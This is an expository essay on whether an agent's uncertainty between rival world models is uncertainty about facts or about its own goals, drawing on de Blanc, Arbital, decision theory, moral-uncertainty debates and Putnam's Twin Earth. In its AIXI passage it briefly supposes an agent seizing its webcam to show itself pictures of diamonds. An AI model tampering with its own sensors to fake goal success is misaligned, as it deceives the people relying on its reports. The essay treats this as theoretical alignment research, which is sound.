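# Is Uncertainty Between Ontologies Uncertainty About the Facts or About One's Own Goals?

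## Goals stated in a world model that may be wrong

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about what it wants. To choose well, it needs a goal and a model of the world that predicts where each action will lead. The goal is nearly always stated in the model's terms. Someone who wants a warm house, for example, relies on a model that contains houses and warmth, but a physicist might describe the same world without mentioning either. If the agent comes to doubt its model, it may be uncertain about the facts or about what it wants, and it is not obvious which. Philosophers of language, decision theorists, and researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed reasoners, including artificial ones) have worked on parts of this problem.

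*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives a simple test case. An agent is told to make as much diamond as possible and has a computer of finite but physically impossible size, so it cannot fail for lack of computing power. The goal is deliberately dull, so nobody has to settle what happiness is. Diamond also seems to have an exact definition. According to *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. It is unclear what the instruction means if physics turns out to have no such atoms at its most basic level.

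Arbital describes hypothetical programmers who know atomic physics but have never heard of the nucleus. Their agent's model is a list of atoms, in which each carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of its bonding partners. The programmers write a rule that counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then experiments reveal the nucleus. Most people would want to say that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons. But the rule doesn't mention protons, and a model built from protons and electrons need not contain any type-6 objects. Rewriting the rule in terms of protons only postpones the problem, because protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something smaller.

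An *ontology*, in this literature, is the set of things and states that exist according to a world model, which the agent uses to describe outcomes. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent wants more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent's goal is stated in an ontology it no longer accepts, so that the goal may be undefined in the new one. In the paper's example, an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and if the agent switches to a quantum ontology, that ontology may contain no reference to atoms at all.

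How an agent behaves in an ontological crisis depends on its design. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a household robot that collects spare change, with a model made of everyday objects and a utility function over those objects. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The utility function can only take a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the new model causes an error and the robot crashes. Dai thinks people are in a similar position, since our everyday models treat the amount of pain someone feels much like a label attached to a "person", and physics contains no such label.

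People don't crash when their world model changes. One commenter under Dai's essay said he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that our values can survive a radical change in low-level physics because everything humans value exists only in high-level models, the ones with tables and chairs in them. They add in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens to values if the high level shifts. In Dai's account, people keep the old ontology and the old values and occasionally use the new physics to make better predictions, which works until they meet cases such as a mind with a vast number of copies.

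Writers disagree even over which human experiences count as ontological crises. The Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* entry gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. Dai replies that it is a mild one at most, because an ontology of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter hardly changes when the number of gods goes to zero. He seems right about the ontology, but the believer's goals may still have depended heavily on there being a god.

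### The expected utility rule

The standard account of choice under uncertainty starts from a utility function that is already in place. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an action $A$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ given that the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is its utility.

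The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility rule with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so taking it is better. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$, so leaving it is better. The right choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as on the ranking of the outcomes.

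The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we replace every utility $U$ with $U' = aU + b$, where $a$ is positive and $b$ is any number, every action's expected utility becomes $a \cdot EU(A) + b$, because the probabilities of the outcomes sum to one. The best action therefore stays the best.

A second entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), explains that once two of the numbers are chosen, a person's preferences determine the rest. For example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 0.75. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4.

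These preferences don't determine how one person's utilities compare with another's. Two people can share all of them even if the three cities range from terrible to wonderful for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other. A utility function measures one set of preferences on its own scale, and without further assumptions there is no way to convert between two such scales. This causes no problem within a single goal.

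### Two ways to lose track of the diamond

Arbital distinguishes two difficulties that are easy to confuse. In the first, "unknown substrate", the programmers or the agent may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and hence may not know what diamond is made of. The example of the nucleus and the quarks is of this kind. In the second, "unknown representation", everyone may know exactly what diamond is, and the difficulty is finding it inside the agent's model.

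The second difficulty is clearest in AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions produce its sensory input and rewards. Each hypothesis is a program. The designer can interpret the program's output, which predicts something like the stream of bits from a webcam, but has no general way to interpret its internal workings. Some program might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the universe in a format nobody knows how to read. Asking the agent for pictures of diamonds instead of actual diamonds doesn't help, because it could seize control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

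According to Arbital, the representation problem will probably arise first in practice, because an agent that revises its own model is likely to find a more efficient way to encode diamond long before it finds new physics. Later work has looked for cases where differences in encoding do no harm. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about everything observable but whose models contain different hidden variables. They prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's. No observation could favor one agent's model over the other's, but whether the concepts of one translate into those of the other is still a substantial question.

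Even this division may be too coarse. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, treats ontology identification as an umbrella term for many problems of differing difficulty. One wide category concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides up the world. For an agent unsure of its own ontology, though, the substrate difficulty is the central one, since a programmer would face the representation difficulty even if everybody already knew the world's physics.

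### One goal or one for each ontology

Suppose the agent gives some credence, or degree of belief, to an old ontology $O_0$ and some to a new one $O_1$, and that nothing it does affects which of them is right. Let $s$ stand for a fully described state of the world in either. The expected utility of an action is then

$$EU(A) = P(O_0)\sum_{s \in O_0} P_A(s \mid O_0)\,U(s) \;+\; P(O_1)\sum_{s \in O_1} P_A(s \mid O_1)\,U(s)$$

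If a single function $U$ covers the states of both ontologies, this is the umbrella rule with a longer list of outcomes, and uncertainty about physics works like uncertainty about the weather. But each ontology may instead have its own function, $U_0$ for $O_0$ and $U_1$ for $O_1$, with its own zero and unit. An agent unsure which physics is right would then also be unsure which function to apply. The question is whether credence over ontologies is just credence over states of the world, or whether each ontology brings its own goal.

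De Blanc's paper mostly keeps uncertainty about the facts separate from uncertainty about goals. The programmer defines a utility function on one ontology, and a procedure based on the structure of the models translates it to the others before anyone switches the agent on. The paper also distinguishes the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in within the model, but at the end de Blanc writes, "We may wish to eliminate this distinction". One could instead specify a single model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest.

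This merger is trivial for beliefs. The states of both ontologies go into one set, and the probability of a state is the probability of its ontology times the probability of the state given that ontology. For values, only some states in the merged set have numbers assigned, and no rule like multiplication fills in the rest. De Blanc lists the matter among the "difficult philosophical problems" that remain, and he doesn't say what would make one way of filling in the missing values correct and another mistaken. So his remark removes a formal distinction but doesn't answer the question about the goal.

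The agent's behavior won't always settle the question either. Arbital describes a version of the diamond maker that can consider only universes of classical atoms. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, the simplest hypothesis it can consider is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world and feeding the results to its webcam. It then tries to make diamond outside the simulation. Arbital points out that an agent with a wider range of hypotheses would behave in exactly the same way if its utility function assigned the same value to every universe made of quarks. In the formula above, if $U(s) = c$ for every state in $O_1$, the second term is $P(O_1) \cdot c$ whatever the agent does, so only the first term affects its choice, just as if $P(O_1)$ were zero.

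The example also shows that a goal may not survive even if the utility function returns a number for every state. The function in the example does this, but the agent still spends its efforts on whatever small probability remains that carbon is fundamental. The agent does worse than Dai's robot, which at least stops.

Where does the correct number come from, then? One commenter on the Arbital page thinks the problem largely an artefact of hand-written definitions. Whatever mechanism first taught the agent what a word such as "programmer" refers to can go on working after the physics changes, and the agent's beliefs about the referent will adjust along with its beliefs about physics. On that view the diamond maker was always after the same stuff and is only finding out what it consists of. Arbital's own advice points the other way, at least for hard cases. If several things in the new model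 match the old description, the agent should ask its programmers and should not optimize for a probabilistic mix, as though one match were the true one and it didn't know which. (Asking has a snag as well. An agent told that programmers are made of carbon atoms may no longer be able to find any programmers.)

Carbon-14 is a hard case because it forms the same kinds of chemical bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. A diamond maker that knows this still has to decide whether carbon-14 counts toward its goal, and further experiments can't settle the question. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person when the facts about chimpanzee brains and abilities are already known.

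Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* makes the same point with a case that looks purely scientific. It describes people who value warmth for its own sake and learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They could value the kinetic energy in the same way, which Arbital recommends by default, or they could conclude that nothing is really warm and stop caring. Both responses are internally consistent, so consistency gives them no reason to prefer one. Arbital treats its recommendation as a normative claim in addition to the physics. Someone who thinks "warmth" referred to kinetic energy from the start would dispute that, and would say that people who stopped caring had misunderstood their own goal.

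An agent that is uncertain between two ontologies needs only expected utility and better evidence about the world if its goal is the same in both. If each ontology has its own goal, the two terms in the expected utility sum are in unrelated units. The agent must then put them on a common scale before adding them, and its choice of action may depend on which scale it picks.

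## Not knowing the facts, not knowing what one values, and there being no fact

An agent may not know which action best serves its goal for any of three reasons. Under *factual uncertainty*, the value of each fully described outcome is fixed, but the agent doesn't know which state of the world is actual. Under *evaluative uncertainty*, the agent doesn't know what value a fully described outcome has, although there is a right answer. Under *indeterminacy*, there is no right answer, because the words of the goal could have several precise meanings and nothing makes one of them correct.

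To tell these three cases apart, suppose the agent learned every non-evaluative fact, meaning every fact except those about what is good or worth wanting. If it now knows what to do, its uncertainty was factual. If it still doesn't know but there is a right answer, its uncertainty was evaluative. If there is no right answer, its goal is indeterminate.

Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, use an example from the decision theorist Leonard Savage. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. She knows what each choice would lead to if the egg is good and if it is rotten, and how much she would mind each outcome. Her uncertainty is factual, because once she learns whether the egg is rotten she has nothing left to work out.

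*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend on either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. If that question has a right answer, her uncertainty is evaluative.

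Suppose a man resolves to read all of Jane Austen's novels and then learns that she left some unfinished. Whether those count may be indeterminate, even if he knows everything about the manuscripts and everything he was thinking when he made the resolution. If he never considered unfinished novels, there may be no answer for him to discover, though he can decide that they count.

The thought experiment separates factual uncertainty from the other two conditions, but it can't separate those two from each other. Someone who thinks there are no facts about the strength of our obligations will think Alice is in the same position as the Austen reader. Alice already has all the other facts, so more information wouldn't settle whether that view is right. Settling it takes an argument about morality or, for the novels, about how resolutions get their meaning.

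It also matters whether the list of facts includes facts about the agent's own mind. Bradley and Drechsler imagine someone who knows every specification of the latest Porsche and Ferrari but still can't choose, being unsure whether speed matters more than safety or comfort. There may already be a fact about how much this person prefers speed to safety, even if finding out takes some experimenting. In that case the uncertainty is factual, and the missing fact is psychological. Bradley and Drechsler think many choices aren't like this. Someone deciding between the violin and fencing will come to appreciate whichever skills they practise, so they have no settled taste to consult beforehand. Even from a complete list of facts, they would learn only that they'd be glad of whichever one they took up.

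### The language in which the facts are stated

The thought experiment has a more serious weakness when we apply it to rival ontologies. We have to state the facts in some language, and the ontologies differ on which language to use.

The diamond maker is uncertain between the old ontology $O_0$ of carbon atoms and the new ontology $O_1$ of smaller particles. With a complete list of facts in the terms of $O_0$, it could count the diamonds, but the list is false if $O_1$ is right. With a complete list in the terms of $O_1$, it would know where every particle is, but it could use this only if it also knew which arrangements of particles are diamond.

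People who think "diamond" always referred to the same stuff will put the sentence "this arrangement is diamond" on the list as one more fact of chemistry, and conclude that the agent's uncertainty was factual. People who think the old word has no settled application to the new particles will leave the sentence off and conclude that the question is still open. The two groups get different results from the same thought experiment because each has to answer the disputed question in order to write the list.

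The thought experiment is still somewhat useful. Which physics is right is a question of fact for both groups, so an agent split between $O_0$ and $O_1$ is at least partly uncertain about the facts. If it learned that $O_1$ was true and still could not compare two arrangements of particles, learning more physics would not solve its remaining problem.

The trouble is also limited to cases where people dispute the translation. The word "rotten" doesn't appear in physics either, but people don't argue about which collections of molecules are rotten eggs.

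### Four types of uncertainty

Bradley and Drechsler's classification of uncertainty helps to show what kind of doubt an agent has when it doubts its own ontology, though they don't discuss such agents. They start from Savage's table for a decision, which has a row for each action, a column for each possible state of the world, and a consequence in each cell. Many statisticians, economists and philosophers assume that all uncertainty is about which column is the actual one, and that a single set of probabilities can represent it. Bradley and Drechsler argue that an agent can also be uncertain about the other parts of the table.

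| Type | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State uncertainty | Which of the possible states is actual | Whether the sixth egg is rotten |
| Ethical uncertainty | What value to attach to a consequence | Whether speed in a car matters more than safety |
| Option uncertainty | What an action would lead to in a given state | Whether an umbrella will keep its owner dry in rain, given that it may have holes or blow inside out |
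| State-space uncertainty | What the possible states are | The tsunami and nuclear meltdown in Japan, which most people would have left out of their plans |

They use "ethical" for anything that matters to the agent, so the word covers the choice of a car as well as questions of right and wrong. Their term "ethical uncertainty" also covers two of the conditions defined above. It applies when values are unknown, which is evaluative uncertainty, and when values don't exist and the agent has to construct them, which is close to indeterminacy.

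Uncertainty of any of the four types can be more or less severe. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and found it fair can confidently put the chance of heads at one half, while someone holding a coin of unknown bias may feel unable to name any number. Bradley and Drechsler call uncertainty mild when the agent has enough information for a precise judgement and severe when the agent has only enough for a partial or imprecise one. With no relevant information, the agent is in ignorance.

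Which kind of uncertainty an agent has between ontologies depends on how much it has worked out so far. An agent that suspects its atomic physics is incomplete, before anyone has thought of protons, faces state-space uncertainty. Bradley and Drechsler consider an agent that adds a catch-all state to its table for "any other contingencies". This partly works if the agent at least knows the range of possible consequences. It converts the state-space uncertainty into state uncertainty, because the agent can't put a probability on the catch-all, and option uncertainty, because it can't tell what its actions would lead to there. When the consequences may be unforeseen as well, they think that on the face of it no such conversion is possible. The diamond maker is in this harder position, since it describes consequences as well as states in terms of atoms.

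Once somebody has worked out the new physics, the agent can list the states of both ontologies, and its doubt about which is right becomes state uncertainty. If it also has no settled way to value the new states, it has ethical uncertainty in Bradley and Drechsler's broad sense.

These may not all come down to state uncertainty. Bradley and Drechsler say that one type can often be partly converted into another, but that the uncertainty becomes more severe in the process. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound.

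In the umbrella example, we can turn option uncertainty into state uncertainty by describing the states in more detail, so that "rain" becomes rain with a certain wind and an umbrella of a certain quality. But nobody can list every relevant condition, and if the world isn't deterministic, even a full list won't determine what happens. We could instead define a state as whatever makes a given action lead to a given consequence, but then it's hard to see what probability to give it.

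We can instead describe the consequence more coarsely, as "being able to open an umbrella". The owner can then be certain of the consequence but unsure how good it is. The diamond maker could likewise describe its outcome as "more of the stuff in this drawer". It would know how to produce that outcome under either physics but would be unsure how good it was.

### Writing the values into the states

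There is a general recipe for turning evaluative uncertainty into state uncertainty. Take each state of the world and add a clause saying what matters. The state "the Ferrari is faster and the Porsche is safer" becomes two states, one ending "and speed matters more" and the other ending "and safety matters more". If $s$ is an ordinary state, $v$ is a claim about what matters, and $U_v$ is the utility function that would be correct if $v$ were true, then

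$$EU(A) = \sum_{s}\sum_{v} P_A(s,v)\,U_v(s)$$

This has the same form as the ordinary expected utility rule, applied to a longer list of states. The agent now has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, defined on the pairs $(s,v)$. This function specifies value by description, as "whatever the correct utility function assigns", which philosophers call a *de dicto* specification. The agent can also now sensibly ask questions about its own doubt, such as whether it is worth delaying a purchase to think about how much it cares about safety.

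Putting both claims into one list of states doesn't fix the size of one utility scale relative to the other. Suppose the buyer thinks the two claims equally likely. If speed matters more, the Ferrari has utility 6 and the Porsche 4. If safety matters more, the Ferrari has 1 and the Porsche 5. The Porsche then has the higher expected utility, 4.5 to the Ferrari's 3.5. If we multiply the utilities under the speed claim by three, they become 18 and 12. The preferences under that claim stay the same, since the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, but the Ferrari now has the higher expected utility, 9.5 to the Porsche's 8.5.

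The probabilities are also a problem. Bradley and Drechsler point out that evaluative claims are much harder to settle than claims about the material world, and they think we normally face severe uncertainty about the evaluative ones. The diamond maker, for instance, can't run an experiment to find out whether its goal covers carbon-14.

Above all, the added clause has to be true or false. Bradley and Drechsler describe several views about what could make it true or false. Ethical cognitivists think there are objective facts about value, and that we can be unsure of them just as we can be unsure whether it will rain. On another view, the clause concerns the agent's own tastes. Ethical subjectivists think the clause can't be about anything beyond the agent's preferences, so they think that pure value uncertainty, where all the ordinary facts are known, doesn't occur. When a goal is indeterminate,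 nothing makes the clause true or false on any of these views. The Austen reader can assign a probability of one half to the claim that unfinished novels count, but there is no fact about whether they do.

Bradley and Drechsler also describe a view on which evaluative uncertainty needs no such clause, because it differs in kind from factual uncertainty. Someone who knows everything about rain can still be unsure how good it is, and their utilities directly reflect this. Bradley and Drechsler call this "value uncertainty all the way down". For example, an agent unsure which of two goods is better may prefer a few of each to a lot of either. When the doubt is mild, the agent can go on maximizing expected utility. When it is severe, Bradley and Drechsler recommend using a set of utility functions and discarding any that experience or reflection rules out, though they leave open how the agent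 should choose in the meantime.

A technical objection to the redescription comes from the philosopher David Lewis, and Bradley and Drechsler restate it in Savage's terms. Suppose that outcomes are either good, with utility 1, or bad, with utility 0. Let $G$ be the claim that doing $A$ has a good outcome. Then

$$EU(A) = 1 \times P(G) + 0 \times (1 - P(G)) = P(G)$$

so how much the agent wants to do $A$ is just how strongly it believes that $A$ is good. In Savage's framework the probability of a state doesn't depend on what the agent does, so becoming certain that it will do $A$ shouldn't change $P(G)$, whatever else it learns. But suppose it learns that either it won't do $A$ or $A$ isn't good. An agent certain of doing $A$ must conclude that $A$ isn't good, while an agent that isn't certain can still think it may be. The two probabilities have come apart, which contradicts the assumption.

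Bradley and Drechsler don't think this refutes the existence of facts about value. One could equally conclude that the probabilities of states sometimes do depend on the agent's actions. But this does suggest that claims about value can't always go into the list of states without other changes to the theory.

### Whether a doubt about value should change what one does

The redescription treats a credence about what matters exactly like a credence about eggs. Some philosophers think this is a mistake even when the numbers are available, because they hold that only factual uncertainty affects what a person ought to do.

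Nobody in this dispute denies that uncertainty about the facts affects what a person ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who can treat a minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which. Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows that it isn't the best drug. "Ought" here is relative to what she believes. In another sense, she ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure.

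In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) argues that moral beliefs usually don't affect this belief-relative "ought". Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting, but she is only 90% sure that the range is empty and 10% sure that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. A speaker has made him 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, without changing Bob's mind about any ordinary fact. If moral risks worked like physical ones, and the wrong would be grave enough if the speaker were right, Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach his daughter, and that his daughter could reasonably resent him if he didn't.

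Harman's main argument concerns blame. A person is blameworthy for an action only if they ought not to have done it given their beliefs. If moral beliefs helped determine what people ought to do, someone completely sure of a false morality would be blameless for acting on it. But she thinks a Mafia member who kills innocent people out of a sincere conviction that loyalty requires it is plainly to blame. Her opponents can deny this, and she concedes that it is controversial.

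Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, defends the same asymmetry. He holds that facts about what is right affect what we ought to do whether or not we know them, while descriptive facts affect it only insofar as we are aware of them.

Harman says she is discussing a moral claim about the agent, not a claim about how the agent might best pursue their goals. Her argument from blame therefore has no obvious counterpart for goals. A diamond maker that pursues the wrong thing because it misunderstood its own goal has failed by its own standards, but this gives nobody a reason to resent it.

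Weatherson's (2014) *Running Risks Morally* extends the asymmetry to a person's own good. Ricky is baking a cake for himself and is fairly sure but not certain that an unmarked bottle holds syrup rather than arsenic. It would be irrational for him to use it. Bruce is nearly certain that only health, happiness and friendship make a life go well, but he gives some credence to the view that higher pleasures, such as art, count for more. He can visit a gallery, which he would enjoy, or play video games with friends, which he would enjoy more. Weatherson stipulates that Bruce's preferred theory of welfare is true, and thinks it rational for him to play the games without hedging.

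Weatherson distinguishes two similar rules. He accepts that it is irrational for Bruce to risk, for no gain, the things his welfare in fact consists in. He rejects the rule that it is irrational for Bruce to risk his welfare, *whatever that turns out to be*. Bruce's only motive for going to the gallery would be a wish for welfare as such, and Weatherson thinks a sensible person wants health and friends instead. He is following Michael Smith, who called the corresponding moral motive a fetish because a good person rescues a drowning child for the child's sake, not in order to do whatever is right.

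Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that hedging requires such a motive and that the motive is bad. He adds that, in any case, the quality of someone's motives doesn't settle what they ought to do. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies to Harman that a rule for acting on one's moral credences specifies what would count as one's best try at doing what one has objective reason to do.

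Weatherson's charge of fetishism looks weak when applied to goals. Suppose a will leaves "my books" to a niece, and the executor doesn't know whether this includes the diaries. The executor wants to do whatever the dead man meant, under that description, and this is not perverse. While unsure, the executor can sensibly avoid burning the diaries. An agent unsure what its own goal covers might reasonably take the same attitude toward its earlier intentions.

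Bruce also does well by ignoring his doubts because he already wants the things that are in fact good for him, an advantage such an agent may lack. Telling the diamond maker to pursue its actual goal is like telling Jill to prescribe the drug that cures. Weatherson would say that every theory has to impose some standard the agent might not accept. Philosophers who want people to act on their moral credences disagree about how, for instance about whether to choose the action most likely to be permissible or the one with the highest expected moral value, and an agent unsure between those rules needs a further rule. This is a fair point against hoping for a standard that depends only on the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't show that beliefs about one's own goal should count for nothing.

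The asymmetry between moral and non-moral uncertainty sometimes implies that doubts about one's goal should count. Harman and Weatherson both accept that uncertainty about non-moral facts matters. Weatherson says that someone who thinks killing is wrong because it kills a soul, and who thinks cows may have souls, acts wrongly by eating them. If what an agent's goal covers depends on its psychology, or on what its words refer to, then doubt about the goal is doubt about a non-moral fact, and should count, as doubt about the arsenic does. Weatherson's argument applies only if the agent is asking what it *should* value. If the goal is indeterminate, neither side's advice applies, because there is no fact about the goal for the agent to be right or wrong about.

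An agent may be unable to tell which of these situations it is in. The philosopher Luca Zanetti discusses an argument, also found in the book by MacAskill and colleagues, that starts from this point. Someone deciding whether to order lobster may not know whether they are unsure about the animal's physiology or about morality. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different responses, it would make sense for them to spend time working out which one they had, and this seems odd. Zanetti isn't convinced, because he thinks a morally uncertain person must know which theories they are torn between and so can tell how much of their doubt is moral. That seems plausible for the lobster but much less so for rival ontologies, where an agent can know both theories in detail and still not know whether "this arrangement is diamond" is a fact about the world or a decision about what to want.

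Harman also concludes that if moral credences don't affect what we ought to do, nothing important depends on how to compare values across moral theories. Likewise, an agent that could ignore its doubts about its goal would use only the utility function that was in fact its own, and would not need a common scale for $U_0$ and $U_1$.

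## The argument that the world fixes what a goal is about

If "diamond" referred to the same stuff before and after the discovery of protons, the diamond maker's doubts about physics are ordinary ignorance of fact. The best support for the claim that it did comes from *externalism about reference*, the view that what a word or thought is about depends on the speaker's surroundings and history as well as the descriptions in the speaker's head. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, credits the view to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On their account, facts that a competent speaker does not grasp can help determine what the speaker's words refer to.

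### Kripke and Putnam on reference

Kripke and Putnam argued against the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. On that view, "water" refers to whatever is clear, drinkable and found in lakes. If the description changes as science does, the reference may change too, and a goal stated in the old words may then be about something else, or about nothing.

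Kripke's best-known example, from the lectures *Naming and Necessity* (1972), is the name "Gödel". The only thing most people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, although Schmidt fits the description. In Kripke's account, someone first gives a person the name, in something like a baptism, and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones and intend to use it for the same person.

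Kripke said much the same about words for natural kinds, such as animals and substances. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) retells his argument about tigers. People describe tigers as striped and four-legged, but the animals might turn out only to have appeared that way. Kripke claims that "tiger" would still refer to them, even though the description was false.

Putnam came to similar conclusions independently. His story, which has become the standard argument for externalism, appears briefly in *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) and at length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975).

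Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth. Many of its people speak English, but the liquid they call "water" isn't H2O. Its chemical formula is long and complicated, and Putnam shortens it to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can distinguish XYZ from water. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, falls as rain, and fills Twin Earth's lakes and oceans.

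If a spaceship from Earth visits Twin Earth, its crew will assume at first that "water" means the same on both planets. Once they discover the liquid's chemistry, they will report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ. Visitors from Twin Earth will report that on Earth it means H2O. Putnam concludes that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water, in our sense of the word.

He then moves the story back to 1750, before either planet had the relevant chemistry. Oscar1 is a typical English speaker on Earth and Oscar2 is his counterpart on Twin Earth. They have the same beliefs, feelings and private thoughts. (Human bodies consist largely of water, so the two can't be duplicates down to the molecule, but Putnam says his stories don't depend on that.) Oscar1's word "water" nevertheless referred to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, and their scientists would have needed about fifty years to find this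 out. Since nothing in the two men's heads accounts for the difference, Putnam concludes that something outside must, and that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

Putnam's argument that "water" already referred to H2O in 1750 starts from how people teach the word. Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is water". The speaker assumes that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of what other people call water, and would take the statement back if the glass turned out to hold gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take any amount of research to answer. People in 1750 might have called XYZ "water", but they would have been wrong to think it was the same liquid as the one in Lake Michigan.

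Putnam writes this relation as "same$_L$", short for "same liquid", and lets it hold between samples in different possible worlds, meaning different ways things might have been. If $s$ is the liquid in the glass and $@$ is the actual world, then

$$x \text{ is water in } w \iff \mathrm{same}_L\big((x,w),\,(s,@)\big)$$

The right-hand side compares $x$ with what the glass contains in the actual world. If it compared $x$ with whatever the glass contains in $w$, XYZ would be water in any world where the glass held XYZ, and Putnam says this isn't what we intend when we point. On his account, "water" is what Kripke calls *rigid*, meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything.

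A speaker can refer to a kind without being able to recognize it. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he relies on other people in his community who can tell the two apart. Someone could therefore have the goal of saving elms and leave it to botanists to identify them.

Putnam's gold example comes closest to a change of ontology. Suppose a piece of metal would have passed every test for gold that Archimedes knew, but a modern chemist can easily tell that it isn't gold. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam thinks he would have been wrong, because by "gold" he meant anything with the same hidden structure as ordinary gold, whatever that structure was. If Archimedes had watched us melt it and seen it separate into two metals, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold.

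Some philosophers don't think later theories are better descriptions of the things earlier theories described. To them, using our chemistry to decide what Archimedes' word for gold referred to is as arbitrary as using a Neanderthal's. Putnam replies that these philosophers should then stop talking about truth and reference across theories. He thinks they shouldn't instead claim that "gold" meant whatever passed the tests of the day, because scientists don't use their words that way.

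### From words to goals

Externalism suggests an argument that uncertainty between ontologies is always factual, at least for goals about natural kinds:

1. A goal is about whatever its terms refer to.
2. Contact with samples, together with the real nature of those samples, fixes what the terms refer to.
3. Rival ontologies are therefore rival hypotheses about one and the same valued thing.
4. The agent can therefore measure amounts of that thing in one unit under all of the ontologies.
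5. Plain expected utility is therefore enough, and the agent doesn't need a separate rule to put the ontologies on a common scale.

Some writers on animal welfare argue in the same way about suffering.

Suppose that an agent wants to save as much water as possible. It knows the liquid in the lakes well, but it has only seen ice on traders' carts and is unsure what ice is. Its credence that ice is water is 0.4. It can save either 10 litres of the liquid or 30 litres' worth of ice, meaning enough ice to melt into 30 litres. The expected amounts of water saved are

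$$\text{liquid: } 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 10 = 10 \qquad \text{ice: } 0.4 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 0 = 12$$

The agent should save the ice, whichever scale we use. If we measured in pints, for example, both numbers would grow by the same factor, and saving the ice would still be the better choice.

The calculation with 10 and 12 assumes that a litre has the same value whichever theory of ice is true. Suppose instead that a litre is worth $a$ if ice isn't water and $b$ if it is. Saving the liquid then has expected value $6a + 4b$ and saving the ice has $12b$, so saving the ice is better only if $b$ is more than three quarters of $a$. If $b$ is half of $a$, the agent should save the liquid, which has expected value $8a$, compared with $6a$ for the ice.

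In this example the assumption is very plausible. The lake contains the same liquid whichever theory of ice is right, and it would be odd if a discovery about ice made the lake more or less valuable. This reason to set $a$ equal to $b$ depends on the claim that both theories are about the same stuff. An agent with only a credence and two disconnected utility functions would have no such reason.

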